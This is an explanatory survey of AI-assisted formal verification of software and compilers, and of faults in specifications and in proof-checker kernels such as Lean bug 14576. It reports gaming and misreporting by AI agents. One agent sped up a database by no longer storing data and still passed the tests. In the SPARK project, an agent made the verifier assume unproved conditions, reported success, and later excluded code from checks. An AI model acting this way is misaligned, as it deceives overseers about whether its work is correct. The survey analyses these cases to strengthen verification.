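The trading firm Jane Street rejected formal methods for 25 years because of the effort they required, except in special cases such as hardware design, but is now building a team to work on them. Its main reason is that models do much of the tedious work and handle the technical details of proof systems, so more programmers can use these systems. Formal methods have also become more useful because agents write code faster than people can review it, and the code is often overcomplicated and breaks rules that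 the rest of the program depends on. A proof could replace some of that review. Agents also work better with precise feedback, and Jane Street has found that they benefit a great deal from type systems that rule out a whole class of errors.

Jane Street still finds that models need human guidance on complex proofs. This is consistent with Aria's perfect score, because Aria worked from an expert-written list of lemmas, which a programmer starting from ordinary software does not have.

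Microsoft is already verifying parts of its cryptographic library, SymCrypt, by translating the Rust code into the proof assistant Lean. The project that develops Lean quotes Son Ho of the SymCrypt team: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it" (Lean, 2026). *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) applies a similar approach to other production cryptography and uses specialised AI systems to complete the proofs. The proofs in both projects assume that the translation from Rust is correct. Cryptography is also a favourable case for verification because the right answers already have exact mathematical definitions.

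For other software, writing the specification may become the most laborious part. De Moura suggests writing a slow program that is obviously correct and using it as the specification for a fast one. Repeated subtraction, for example, is far too slow for most purposes, but it could specify a fast division routine. A model would write the fast version and prove that both always give the same answer.

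Proofs can also make it safer to let agents optimise code aggressively. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent that made a database six times faster by making it stop storing the data. The new version passed every test, but a checker that required a proof that saved data survives would have rejected it, because no such proof was possible.

Lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, was an early trial of this approach. Kim Morrison of the Lean project had Claude translate the library and prove that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data, at every compression level, for files under one gibibyte. De Moura told The Peterman Post that this took a week. Agents then repeatedly rewrote the code to make it faster, and could keep a change only if the proof still worked, so nobody had to inspect each rewrite in detail.

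In one benchmark, Lean-zip compressed 212 megabytes of files in 4.57 seconds, while a Rust library took 5.77 seconds. Other libraries were faster than both, and Lean-zip used more memory. The theorem does not require the compressed file to be smaller than the input, so a program that just copied its input would satisfy it. The agents therefore needed benchmarks as well as the proof.

Lorica suggests starting by using AI and formal methods to look for bugs, rather than trying to verify a whole application. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, looked for bugs this way in the software that developers use to build agents on Claude. A few prompts led to 16 proposed fixes, including some for errors that depend on the order in which operations happen.

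Verified software can still have bugs in the parts the proof does not cover. The blog post *who watches the watchers* (kirancodes.me) describes two that affected Lean-zip. The first was in the code that opens zip archives, which had no theorems about it. That code used a size written in the file without checking it, so an attacker could make the program request an enormous amount of memory. The second was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, and it let a program write past the end of a block of memory.

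## Verified compilers and proofs about compiled code

kirancodes.me found the bug in Lean's runtime by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Lean-zip's proof missed it because it was about Lean source code, and processors don't run Lean. They run machine code, which a compiler produces from the source and links with supporting code such as the runtime. A proof about source code applies to the running program only if all of this is correct.

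### Half of minus one

Suppose a C program computes `x / 2`, where x is a whole number. C rounds the result towards zero, so −1 / 2 is 0. Division is slow, so compilers usually replace this one with a shift, which moves the binary digits of x one place to the right. But a shift rounds down, so it turns −1 into −1. A correct compiler therefore adds 1 to x before the shift if x is negative. A compiler that omitted this step would give the wrong answer whenever x is negative and odd, and the right answer otherwise. Somebody using that compiler could prove the source program correct and still get wrong answers when running it.

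There are three ways to close this gap:

| Method | What is proved | When the work has to be repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Verified compiler | The compiler translates every program correctly | When the compiler changes |
| Translation validation | One compiled program matches its source | At every compilation, usually by software |
| Machine-code proof | One compiled program has the property | For every new binary |

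All three need an exact description of what each processor instruction does, and a mistake in that description can undermine any of them.

### CompCert's theorem

CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed at the French research institute Inria. Leroy explains in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that they built it so that safety properties proved about source code would also hold for the compiled code. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) describes the proof for the later stages, which turn a simple intermediate language into PowerPC assembly code. By Leroy's 2011 talk *Verifying a compiler*, the verified part had taken 50,000 lines of Coq and four person-years. CompCert 3.16, released in September 2025, also generates code for ARM, RISC-V and x86.

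The main theorem is called semantic preservation. Write Comp(S) = OK(C) if the compiler turns source program S into code C without reporting an error, and Beh(P) for the set of observable behaviours of a program P. The theorem, which CompCert's website gives in words, is then:

If Comp(S) = OK(C), then for every b in Beh(C) there is some b′ in Beh(S) such that b improves on b′.

A behaviour consists of the program's inputs and outputs, in order, and whether it finishes, runs forever or performs an undefined operation. S may have several allowed behaviours, because C lets the compiler choose, for example, which of two functions to call first in `f() + g()`. Usually "b improves on b′" means that they are the same. But if b′ ends in an undefined operation, such as writing past the end of an array, b has to match b′ only up to that point.

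Suppose someone has proved that every behaviour of S meets a specification and that none performs an undefined operation. Then every behaviour of C is also a behaviour of S, so C meets the specification too. Without the proof about S, the theorem guarantees much less. For example, if S has a buffer overflow, C may do anything once the overflow happens.

CompCert translates a program in a series of passes. Each pass is proved separately, because if every pass preserves the program's behaviour, the whole series does too. For a pass that replaces `x / 2` with other instructions, the proof must show that they give the same result for every x. More generally, the proof relates states of the program before the pass to states after it, and shows that each step of the old program corresponds to some steps of the new one. The languages inside the compiler are deterministic, so the new program has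 only one possible behaviour for given inputs, which must be the one the proof has matched to the old program.

The theorem allows the compiler to fail without producing code, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it, just as an agent that does nothing satisfies most safety properties. Such a failure matters much less than a wrong translation would, because users quickly notice when a compiler rejects their programs.

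### Parts the proof does not reach

The theorem starts from a syntax tree, after other code has preprocessed, parsed and type-checked the program's text. It ends at assembly code, so the trusted base includes the assembler and linker that produce the final binary. The trusted base also includes the formal descriptions of C and of each processor, Rocq's proof kernel, and the software that turns the compiler from Rocq into an executable program.

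Semantic preservation also covers only observable behaviour. For example, if a program overwrites a password in memory after using it and nothing reads that memory again, a compiler may delete the overwriting step. The program's inputs and outputs stay the same, but the password remains in memory for an attacker to find. Running time can also reveal a secret, and a compiler can introduce such a leak without violating semantic preservation. Gilles Barthe and colleagues proved in 2020 that a modified CompCert preserves one important defence against timing leaks, but they needed a separate theorem.

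### Testing compilers with random programs

*Finding and understanding bugs in C compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The programs avoid undefined operations and print a checksum of their variables at the end. The tester compiles each program with several compilers and runs the results. If the checksums differ, at least one compiler is wrong, so the tester can find bugs without knowing the right answer in advance.

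"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler tested, including GCC and LLVM, which compile much of the world's software, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. The bugs affected ordinary features such as loops and arithmetic.

Yang and colleagues also found bugs in CompCert, but they were in its unproved parts. One arose because the description of PowerPC instructions omitted a 16-bit limit on a number. When a function had too many local variables, CompCert produced an instruction that the processor cannot represent. A proof based on that description could not have caught the error, but the assembler did.

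Yang and colleagues, quoted in slides from the Hasp Project, reported that in early 2011 the development version of CompCert was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors. They had spent about six years of processor time looking. This is good evidence for formal verification, because the same tests kept finding errors in the optimisation stages of the other compilers. But most developers still use GCC or LLVM, which support more of the features they want and usually produce faster programs.

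### A compiler that compiles itself

In 1984, Ken Thompson described a C compiler that inserts a back door whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. It also recognises its own source code and adds both behaviours to the new compiler. The attacker can then delete the malicious code from the compiler's source. Anyone who reads the source of both programs will find nothing wrong, and recompiling the compiler with itself won't remove the malicious code.

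CakeML, a verified compiler for a functional language based on Standard ML, deals with this problem more thoroughly than CompCert. Ramana Kumar, Magnus Myreen and colleagues presented it in 2014. Its proof, in the proof assistant HOL4, covers compilation from the program's text to the bytes of machine code, including the code that manages memory. The team ran the compiler on its own source inside HOL4, which produced a binary of the compiler and a proof that the binary is correct. No other compiler had to translate it, so none could pass on a hidden back door of the kind Thompson described.

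The theorem allows a compiled program to stop early if it runs out of memory, so the program may fail to give an answer, but it never gives a wrong one. A later project connected CakeML to a small processor with its own correctness proof, so the proofs extend down to a description of the circuit.

### Checking one compilation at a time

Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed translation validation in 1998. The compiler can be as complicated as its developers like, because separate software compares its output with its input. In the `x / 2` example, the software asks a solver whether any x satisfies

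x / 2 ≠ x ≫ 1,

where ≫ is the shift. The solver returns x = −1, and the software rejects the translation. With the extra step for negative numbers, the solver proves that no such x exists.

Loops make this harder, because the checker has to work out which points in the two programs correspond. Alive2, a tool for LLVM, avoids the problem by unrolling loops a limited number of times. Like other bounded checks, it is therefore better at finding errors than at ruling them out. When Nuno Lopes and colleagues ran it on LLVM's own tests in 2021, they found 47 new bugs.

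In 2013, Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein used validation to prove that the seL4 kernel binary GCC produced at a moderate optimisation level matched the verified C code. They did not have to trust or modify GCC, but the proof did not cover the kernel's hand-written assembly.

CompCert uses the same idea internally. Unverified code chooses which variables will share the processor's few registers, and a verified checker confirms that no variable overwrites another that the program still needs. Vericoding also follows an unreliable search with a reliable check. A language model could do the searching in a compiler, for example by proposing faster machine code for a function. If a sound validator accepted the code, it would be safe to use without anyone reading it.

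### Compilers written by AI

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic published a C compiler that a team of 16 Claude agents had written in Rust, at a cost of about $20,000. It had about 100,000 lines of code and could compile a version of Linux for x86, ARM and RISC-V. Nobody proved the compiler correct, and the agents relied instead on existing compiler tests and comparisons with GCC. It passed about 99% of the tests in most test suites. To find errors in compiling Linux, a script compiled most of the files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was probably in the selected files.

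Testing is an effective way to find bugs, but it can't find errors that no test triggers, and Csmith found errors in compilers with long histories of testing. A deliberate back door would be even harder to find. Thompson's trick activates only when the compiler recognises a particular program, which a test suite may not include.

AI models can now write proofs for smaller tools that run or translate code. One agent wrote an interpreter for the 47 instructions of the basic RISC-V set, along with a formal specification and proofs in Rocq, within 30 minutes and without human help. Software then translated the interpreter into C++, and the C++ version passed 265 tests and survived 12 hours of fuzzing. But the agent also wrote the specification, and a language model wrote the tests, so both could contain the same misreading of the RISC-V manual.

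Claude has also written a Rust interpreter for a subset of Python. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that a proof written in Verus shows that the interpreter follows the semantics of CPython, the standard implementation. The proof relies on a formal description of what Python programs do, and that description could be wrong. Anthropic therefore compared the interpreter with CPython on more than 1.7 million random programs, much as Csmith compares C compilers. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the roughly 850 programs that gave different results were all known edge cases.

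### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

The Python interpreter was part of a larger project by Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, the libraries all come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes widely used software.

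Existing libraries rarely have formal specifications, and writing one for each would have taken a lot of expert work. But libraries in OSS-Fuzz already have fuzz tests, which are short functions that take a string of bytes and pass it to the library. For a library that reads JSON, a common data format, the function might parse the bytes, print the result as text and free the memory. The fuzzer calls this function repeatedly with different bytes and records any that cause a crash. It creates new inputs mainly by altering earlier ones that reached new parts of the code.

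Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected outcome of each test into a theorem. For a compiled test program P, it has roughly this form:

For every byte string x shorter than 64 MB, P exits normally when the modelled machine runs it on x.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude wrote proofs for 239 fuzz tests and that Rocq's kernel checked them. The proofs show that each test exits normally, meaning without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of byte strings covered has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all. The work took a few weeks.

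Attempting such a proof can reveal a bug. Suppose a JSON parser keeps its current position in one processor register and the end of the input in another. Each instruction that reads a character is safe only if the position is before the end. After a backslash, the parser moves forward and reads the next character without checking the position. The proof fails at this read because the two registers could be equal, which happens when the last character of the input is a backslash.

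A fuzzer would probably find that bug within seconds. But if an error occurs only when eight bytes of the input have one exact value, finding it at 10,000 random attempts a second would take about 58 million years on average. Fuzzers can often do better by tracking which branches a program takes, but an arithmetic overflow may not change any branch until after it has caused harm. Rare values are no harder to cover with a proof than common ones.

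OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One, now listed as CVE-2026-56132, was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Others were logic errors. These libraries had already been fuzzed continuously, so the bugs are strong evidence that proofs can catch errors that fuzzing misses.

The proofs contain about 180 million lines of Rocq. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a binary with 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. People only have to read the theorems and the description of the machine, which are far shorter.

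The 20 person-years behind seL4 produced a proof of what every system call does. This project took a few weeks, but most of its theorems establish only that nothing goes visibly wrong, so comparing the two efforts by time alone would be misleading. The project did cover 123 libraries that nobody had written with verification in mind, and their developers did not have to rewrite them in another language.

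### What the 239 theorems cover

| | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Whatever the 239 tests run | Functions and settings that the tests never use |
| Inputs | Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Failures | Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions | Wrong output that no assertion checks |
| Program | One thread, with all libraries built in | Several threads, or libraries loaded at run time |
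| Machine | A model of RISC-V and Linux with a fixed memory budget | x86, ARM and faulty hardware |

The strength of a theorem depends on the test it came from. If a test compresses the input, decompresses it and checks that the result is unchanged, the theorem establishes that decompression always recovers the original input. A theorem from a test that only calls the parser would still be true if the parser returned an empty document for every input. Claude also proved a stronger result about the zlib code in the Linux kernel. OpenNET describes that code as conforming to RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. The proof covers the code's output as well as the absence of crashes.

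The same weakness affects the fixes. A fix that made the parser reject every file would also prevent crashes, so maintainers still need tests, or a specification of the correct output, to check that a proved fix has not broken the library. When Claude has changed a library, the theorem applies only to the changed version, and users of the original get no guarantee until the maintainers adopt the fix.

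EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no code changes and the specifications for targets that Claude could not prove. The 239 are therefore the successes from a larger set. Anthropic is also releasing trusted components that it had not published before and has invited others to check the work. Such checks are important because a mistake in the model of the machine could affect all the theorems at once.

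### From RISC-V to the computers people use

Few people run these libraries on RISC-V, and a proof about one binary does not automatically apply to another binary from the same source. For example, C lets each platform decide whether a plain `char` can be negative. It ranges from 0 to 255 on RISC-V Linux and from −128 to 127 on x86 Linux. If a library uses a `char` to index a table of 256 entries, the RISC-V binary is safe, but the x86 binary reads memory before the start of the table whenever the `char` is negative. The RISC-V theorem would be true, but the bug would still affect most users. Most memory errors in the source would probably appear in both binaries, so the RISC-V proofs are still good evidence about the x86 versions, though they do not prove those versions safe.

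A source-level proof combined with CompCert would cover more processors than a proof about an x86 binary, since CompCert supports all the major processor families. But somebody would have to prove that the source has no undefined behavior under C's complicated rules, and the developers would have to switch compilers. Leip (2026) argues in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* for proving binaries directly, because the model is simpler, the compiler doesn't have to be trusted, and the method works for code in any programming language, including hand-written machine code.

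Leip's team at the security company Zellic, working with V12, started on x86 in mid-September 2026. Using frontier AI models with expert guidance, the team built a Lean model of x86 programs running under Linux. The work is difficult partly because of the instruction set and partly because of glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Before an ordinary C program reaches its first line, glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl, the simpler library in Anthropic's study, does on RISC-V. The string-comparison function that glibc uses on the team's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, compared with 14 and 4 in musl's.

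By the end of October, the team had published a proof about a complete run of one x86 program, from when Linux loads it until it exits. Leip believes it is the first of its kind. The theorem guarantees that every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way. glibc may crash before that point, but the theorem limits what the program can output if it does. The theorem also assumes one particular processor, that Linux never refuses a request for memory, and that nothing outside interferes with the program. The program has a single thread and all its libraries built in, so proofs that cover threads and libraries loaded at run time remain to be done on x86 as well.

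### The AI model as prover

In all this work, the AI model writes proofs about conventional software. As in vericoding, nobody has to trust the model, and its weights do not appear in any of the theorems.

The theorems therefore cannot establish anything about how Claude behaves as an agent, but they can make the software around an agent safer. Suppose an agent's framework uses libexpat to read untrusted XML files. A buffer overflow could let a malicious file take over the framework, bypassing both the model and the permission policy. A proof that covers the binary in use would rule out that attack, but not a prompt injection in a well-formed file.

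## Valid proofs of the wrong statement, and faults in proof checkers

A proof that a program meets its specification is useful only if the specification is right and the proof checker works. Consider this Dafny program, whose specification asks for a sorted output:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

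The `ensures` line requires that no element of the output `b` be larger than a later one. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list, which has no elements out of order, so Dafny accepts the program.

The specification should also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. In Dafny, the condition `multiset(a) == multiset(b)` does this by comparing how often each number appears. Comparing only which numbers appear would be too weak, because a program could then turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3].

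### Specifications that restrict too little

For an input x and an output y, write P(x) for the precondition, Q(x, y) for the postcondition and R(x, y) for what the user actually wants. The verifier's proof concerns only P and Q. A specification is:

- **underspecified** if some x and y satisfy P(x) and Q(x, y) but not R(x, y);
- **vacuous** if no x satisfies P(x);
- **tautological** if every y satisfies Q(x, y) whenever P(x) holds.

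The sorting specification is underspecified. Adding the precondition `|a| < 0` would make it vacuous, because no list has a negative length, and Dafny would then accept any program. Dafny would reject calls to that program from other verified code, but unverified code could still call it. The postcondition `|b| >= 0` would be tautological, since every list satisfies it. The PocketFlow rule that restricted an empty list had a similar fault. A specification that no program can meet does less harm, because the verifier rejects every attempt and somebody notices.

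Models that translate mathematics into formal statements often produce vacuous ones. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test from FaithformBench, a benchmark by Cornish and colleagues. The test gave a translation model the false step "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false step became provable. Cornish and colleagues found silent changes like this in every fine-tuned translator they tested, and the translators that handled correct statements best made them most often.

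A theorem can also be about the wrong program. If a model reads code and writes a formal description of it, a proof about the description applies to the code only if the two match. Tolmach and Klaus report that researchers asked Claude to describe how Etcd, a database, implements the Raft algorithm. Claude returned essentially the description in the original Raft paper. This description passed every formal check but had little to do with Etcd. Across frontier models, such descriptions scored near 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the code.

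### A benchmark with 80 faulty specifications

People make these mistakes too. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 small programming problems in Lean, each with an English description and a human-written reference specification. A model must first write its own specification from the English description and prove it equivalent to the reference. It must then write a program and prove that it meets the reference specification.

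In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 on the whole CLEVER benchmark and investigated the failures. They found that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong, many because they were too weak. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. An earlier audit that tested the specifications on generated inputs had flagged only 18 problems. The people who wrote these specifications knew they would serve as an answer key, so specifications for ordinary software may well be worse.

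The audit also found faults in CLEVER's scoring method. The descriptions of 13 problems have more than one reasonable reading, and a specification fails if it follows a different reading from the reference. In its first run, Claude wrote 147 specifications that the agents judged reasonable, but it could prove only 59 equivalent to the reference. Sosso and colleagues then asked Claude to list all the reasonable readings of 105 problems. It produced 290 candidates, of which 15 matched. The method can also accept bad specifications. Any two specifications that no program can satisfy are logically equivalent, so an unsatisfiable answer would pass if the reference was also unsatisfiable.

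These faults had made models look much worse at vericoding than they were. CLEVER's original evaluation allowed ten minutes per problem and recorded one complete success in 161 problems. The new agents had 59 successes under the same criterion, and they succeeded on up to 96.2% of the problems whose fixed parts were correct.

### Defects that survived every proof

Larger software has more places for such gaps. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes about 78,000 lines of security software in Ada and SPARK, nearly all written by AI agents. SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, proved all 49,280 conditions it generated. The work took little human time. The encryption scheme FrodoKEM, for example, needed about six hours of human supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable version. But for most of the software, the proofs ruled out only run-time errors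 such as overflow and out-of-bounds access. Only simpler components, such as hash functions, were also proved to compute the right answer.

One defect was in the agent's version of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. The two computers first agree on a secret K and compute a hash H of their opening messages. From these they derive several keys, each identified by a letter X. Writing ‖ for joining two strings, the standard requires

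key = hash(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session identifier),

but the agent's code computed

key = hash(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session identifier).

No specification covered the order, so every proof succeeded. The opening exchange also worked, because it does not use these keys. The error appeared only when the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. A test between two copies of the agent's program would have missed it, because both copies would have derived the same wrong keys.

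FrodoKEM had a different defect. Its encoder always packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right only for the smallest version of the scheme. The proofs all succeeded, and the official test cases for the smallest version passed, but the test cases for the larger versions exposed the error.

An agent working on another encryption scheme, ML-KEM, could not prove some of the conditions, so it had the verifier assume them and reported success. A human reviewer noticed. Philipp prohibited this in the agent's instructions, but the agent later excluded code from verification in many places instead. Code that handles network connections needs such exclusions, so an automatic ban would be too strict, and reviewers still have to judge each case. A count of proved conditions is therefore informative only alongside a list of what the verifier skipped or assumed.

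### Ways to test a specification

Developers can test a specification before anyone writes the program. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a method that uses example inputs with correct outputs. The specification should accept each correct output and reject altered versions of it. The share of altered outputs rejected measures how strict the specification is.

In one case, GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and prohibited repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the right output is [2, 3], and some altered outputs give these results:

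| Altered output | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3, 4] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [] | Accepts | Rejects |

The corrected version requires an element to be in the result exactly when it is in both lists. The method needs correct examples, and the altered outputs have to resemble mistakes people or models make.

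Once a program exists, developers can also break it deliberately and check that its proof fails. In the SSH case, swapping H and X would have left every proof intact, which would have shown that the specification did not fix their order, though not which order was right. In a project whose proofs cover mainly run-time errors, many other changes would also go undetected, so developers could easily overlook the swap among them.

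Another approach checks whether the code, the formal specification and the English description agree. Clover, which Chuyue Sun and colleagues presented in 2023, uses a verifier to check the code against the specification. For the other comparisons, a language model regenerates one of the three from another, and Clover checks whether the new version matches the original. The empty-list sorting program would pass the verifier, but a model given only the description "sort this list" would almost certainly write a program with different outputs, so Clover would reject the set. In a test on small Dafny programs, Clover accepted up to 87% of the correct sets and none of the incorrect ones.

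Unlike a proof, Clover's comparisons depend on the language model's weights. If the model misreads a description the same way each time, all three parts may agree and still be wrong. The CLEVER audit shows the opposite problem, where two reasonable specifications disagree because the description is ambiguous.

Developers can also hide the code from whoever writes the specification, because someone who sees the code may describe what it does, including its bugs. For example, a specification copied from the FrodoKEM encoder would have required two bits per number in every version. In the PocketFlow experiment, the model wrote the empty rule only when it could see the code, although that is a single case. Hiding the code does not help if both writers misunderstand the standard in the same way.

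Human review is still necessary, since a person can compare a specification with a published standard. But people also make mistakes. Experts approved GPT-4's incomplete specification, and people wrote CLEVER's faulty references. Replacing human reviewers with language models does not solve this. Tolmach and Klaus cite research in which models judging Verus specifications missed a quarter of the failures.

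### What the user wanted

Suppose a user asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], it might return [1, 2, 3, 4], keeping one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], dropping every number that appears more than once. A model can write a precise specification for either reading and prove that a program meets it. Lahiri calls turning informal requests into checkable specifications "intent formalisation", and points out that only the user can say whether the specification is right.

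No proof can show that a specification matches what the user wants, because a proof connects one formal statement to another and what the user wants is not a formal statement. If the user writes it down formally, the result is another specification, which may also be wrong. When a model writes both the specification and the program, the proof can still be valid, but whether it guarantees anything the user cares about depends on how well the model understood the request.

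Software can help users check that understanding. TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which their outputs differ, and prompts the user to identify the right outputs. For a request to find the elements shared by two lists, the user might have to decide whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written programs they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. These were short benchmark problems, and a user would have to answer far more questions for a large system. The user may also not know the answer, because people often discover what they want only when a difficult case comes up.

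Partial specifications can still catch errors. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from large Java projects.

Mathematicians face a similar problem when a model translates an English proof into Lean. The model may change the argument until Lean accepts it, so the formal proof can be valid while the English one contains an error. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) find in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to its written proof. If the Lean statement is right, the formal proof still establishes the theorem, but it does not verify the written argument.

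Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities in every mathematical text, even with access to a procedure that solves the halting problem. Like Rice's theorem, this result is about methods that must work in all cases. Authors can still remove the ambiguities from a particular text by rewriting it.

### Why proof assistants have a small kernel

Even a perfect specification doesn't help if the checker accepts invalid proofs. Proof assistants contain a lot of code for finding proofs, and many users now add an AI model. Either may be faulty, but in Lean both must produce a proof term, which is a complete record of the logical steps, and the kernel checks every step. A mistake in the search normally produces a term that the kernel rejects.

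A fault in the kernel itself is much more serious. If the kernel accepts a proof of a contradiction, it will accept a proof of any statement. A model that found such a fault could "prove" that a program with a back door is secure.

### Lean bug 14576

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with AI help, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The file exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, so it did not settle the conjecture. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug as issue 14576. Lean's developers posted a fix within about an hour.

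De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) traces the bug to nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by the ways of building its values. It is nested if it appears inside another type, as when a tree contains a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates these definitions into a simpler form. In some cases, the translation dropped part of the original definition, and the kernel never checked that part's type. The fix makes the kernel check it, and a later change adds a stricter test of the same definitions.

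Users were unlikely to trigger the bug by accident, because Lean's front end, which processes the code they write, catches the faulty definition. The Collatz file bypassed the front end and reached the kernel directly. Some people suggested closing that route, but de Moura argues that the kernel must reject bad proofs on its own, without relying on other components to stop them first. That is right for AI-written proofs, because a kernel exists so that people don't have to trust the prover.

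The Collatz file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. Nanoda did not share the kernel's bug but had an unrelated one, which its developers had already fixed by the time Gopinathan reported the kernel bug. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its code for this part was ported from the official version.

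### Is it worth checking a proof twice?

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, is sceptical of independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) knows of no case in which one caught an error that had passed a proof assistant's kernel, and notes that storing complete proofs for rechecking takes a lot of memory. Paulson prefers a smaller kernel. Isabelle's developers build inductive types from a few basic axioms using code outside the kernel, so a mistake in that code cannot introduce a contradiction. Lean's kernel handles these types directly, so it contains more code that must be correct. Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone who cares mainly about soundness.

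Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find several more programming mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This shows that the two checkers often fail in different places. It does not quite answer Paulson, because researchers were looking for these bugs and nobody had relied on a false proof.

Multiplying the two checkers' failure rates can understate the remaining risk, because it assumes that the checkers fail independently. Someone who wants a false proof accepted can search for one that exploits a bug in each checker, as the Collatz file did. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* therefore advises users who might receive malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

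### Checkers with their own proofs

Proving a checker correct protects against programming mistakes more reliably than adding more unproved checkers. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) presents con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can never accept a contradiction if the set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents a consistent logic of this strength from proving its own consistency. Con-leche checks Mathlib, Lean's 2.5-million-line mathematics library, in about 100 seconds.

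The trusted base still includes the official kernel, which checked con-leche's proof, and the compiler and runtime that run con-leche. To reduce the risk from the compiler and runtime, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the Rust version, con-ron, refines con-leche's algorithm. The same bug is unlikely to occur in both Lean's compiler and Rust's. Mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026, as Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche*.

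Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. The agent in the SPARK project evaded its verifier unasked, but it needed only a standard feature of the language, and a kernel bug is much harder to find. AI models are getting better at finding such bugs, though. A week before the Collatz bug, Lean's developers fixed another soundness bug, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* credits Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding it.

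### Checks for AI-written proofs

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed as potentially malicious. It sets out a series of increasingly strict checks:

| Check | Faults it can catch | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's editor marks the theorem as proved | Unfinished steps in this theorem | Everything the file imports |
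| List the axioms the proof uses | Unfinished proofs and extra assumptions in imported files | The honesty of the imported files' authors |
| Run the stored proofs through the kernel again | Code that bypassed the kernel | The format of the stored files and the meaning of the statement |
| Use comparator with an independent kernel | A substituted statement, malicious code, or a bug in one kernel | The user's own statement, the sandbox, and the absence of a bug in every kernel |

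Comparator checks that a submitted proof proves a statement the user has written separately. It builds the proof inside a sandbox and checks it outside. Since October 2026, the command `lake check --paranoid` has rechecked a project with the official kernel and four others, including con-leche and con-ron. De Moura warns that external checking does not yet scale to the largest projects mathematicians are proposing, which would have more than a billion lines.

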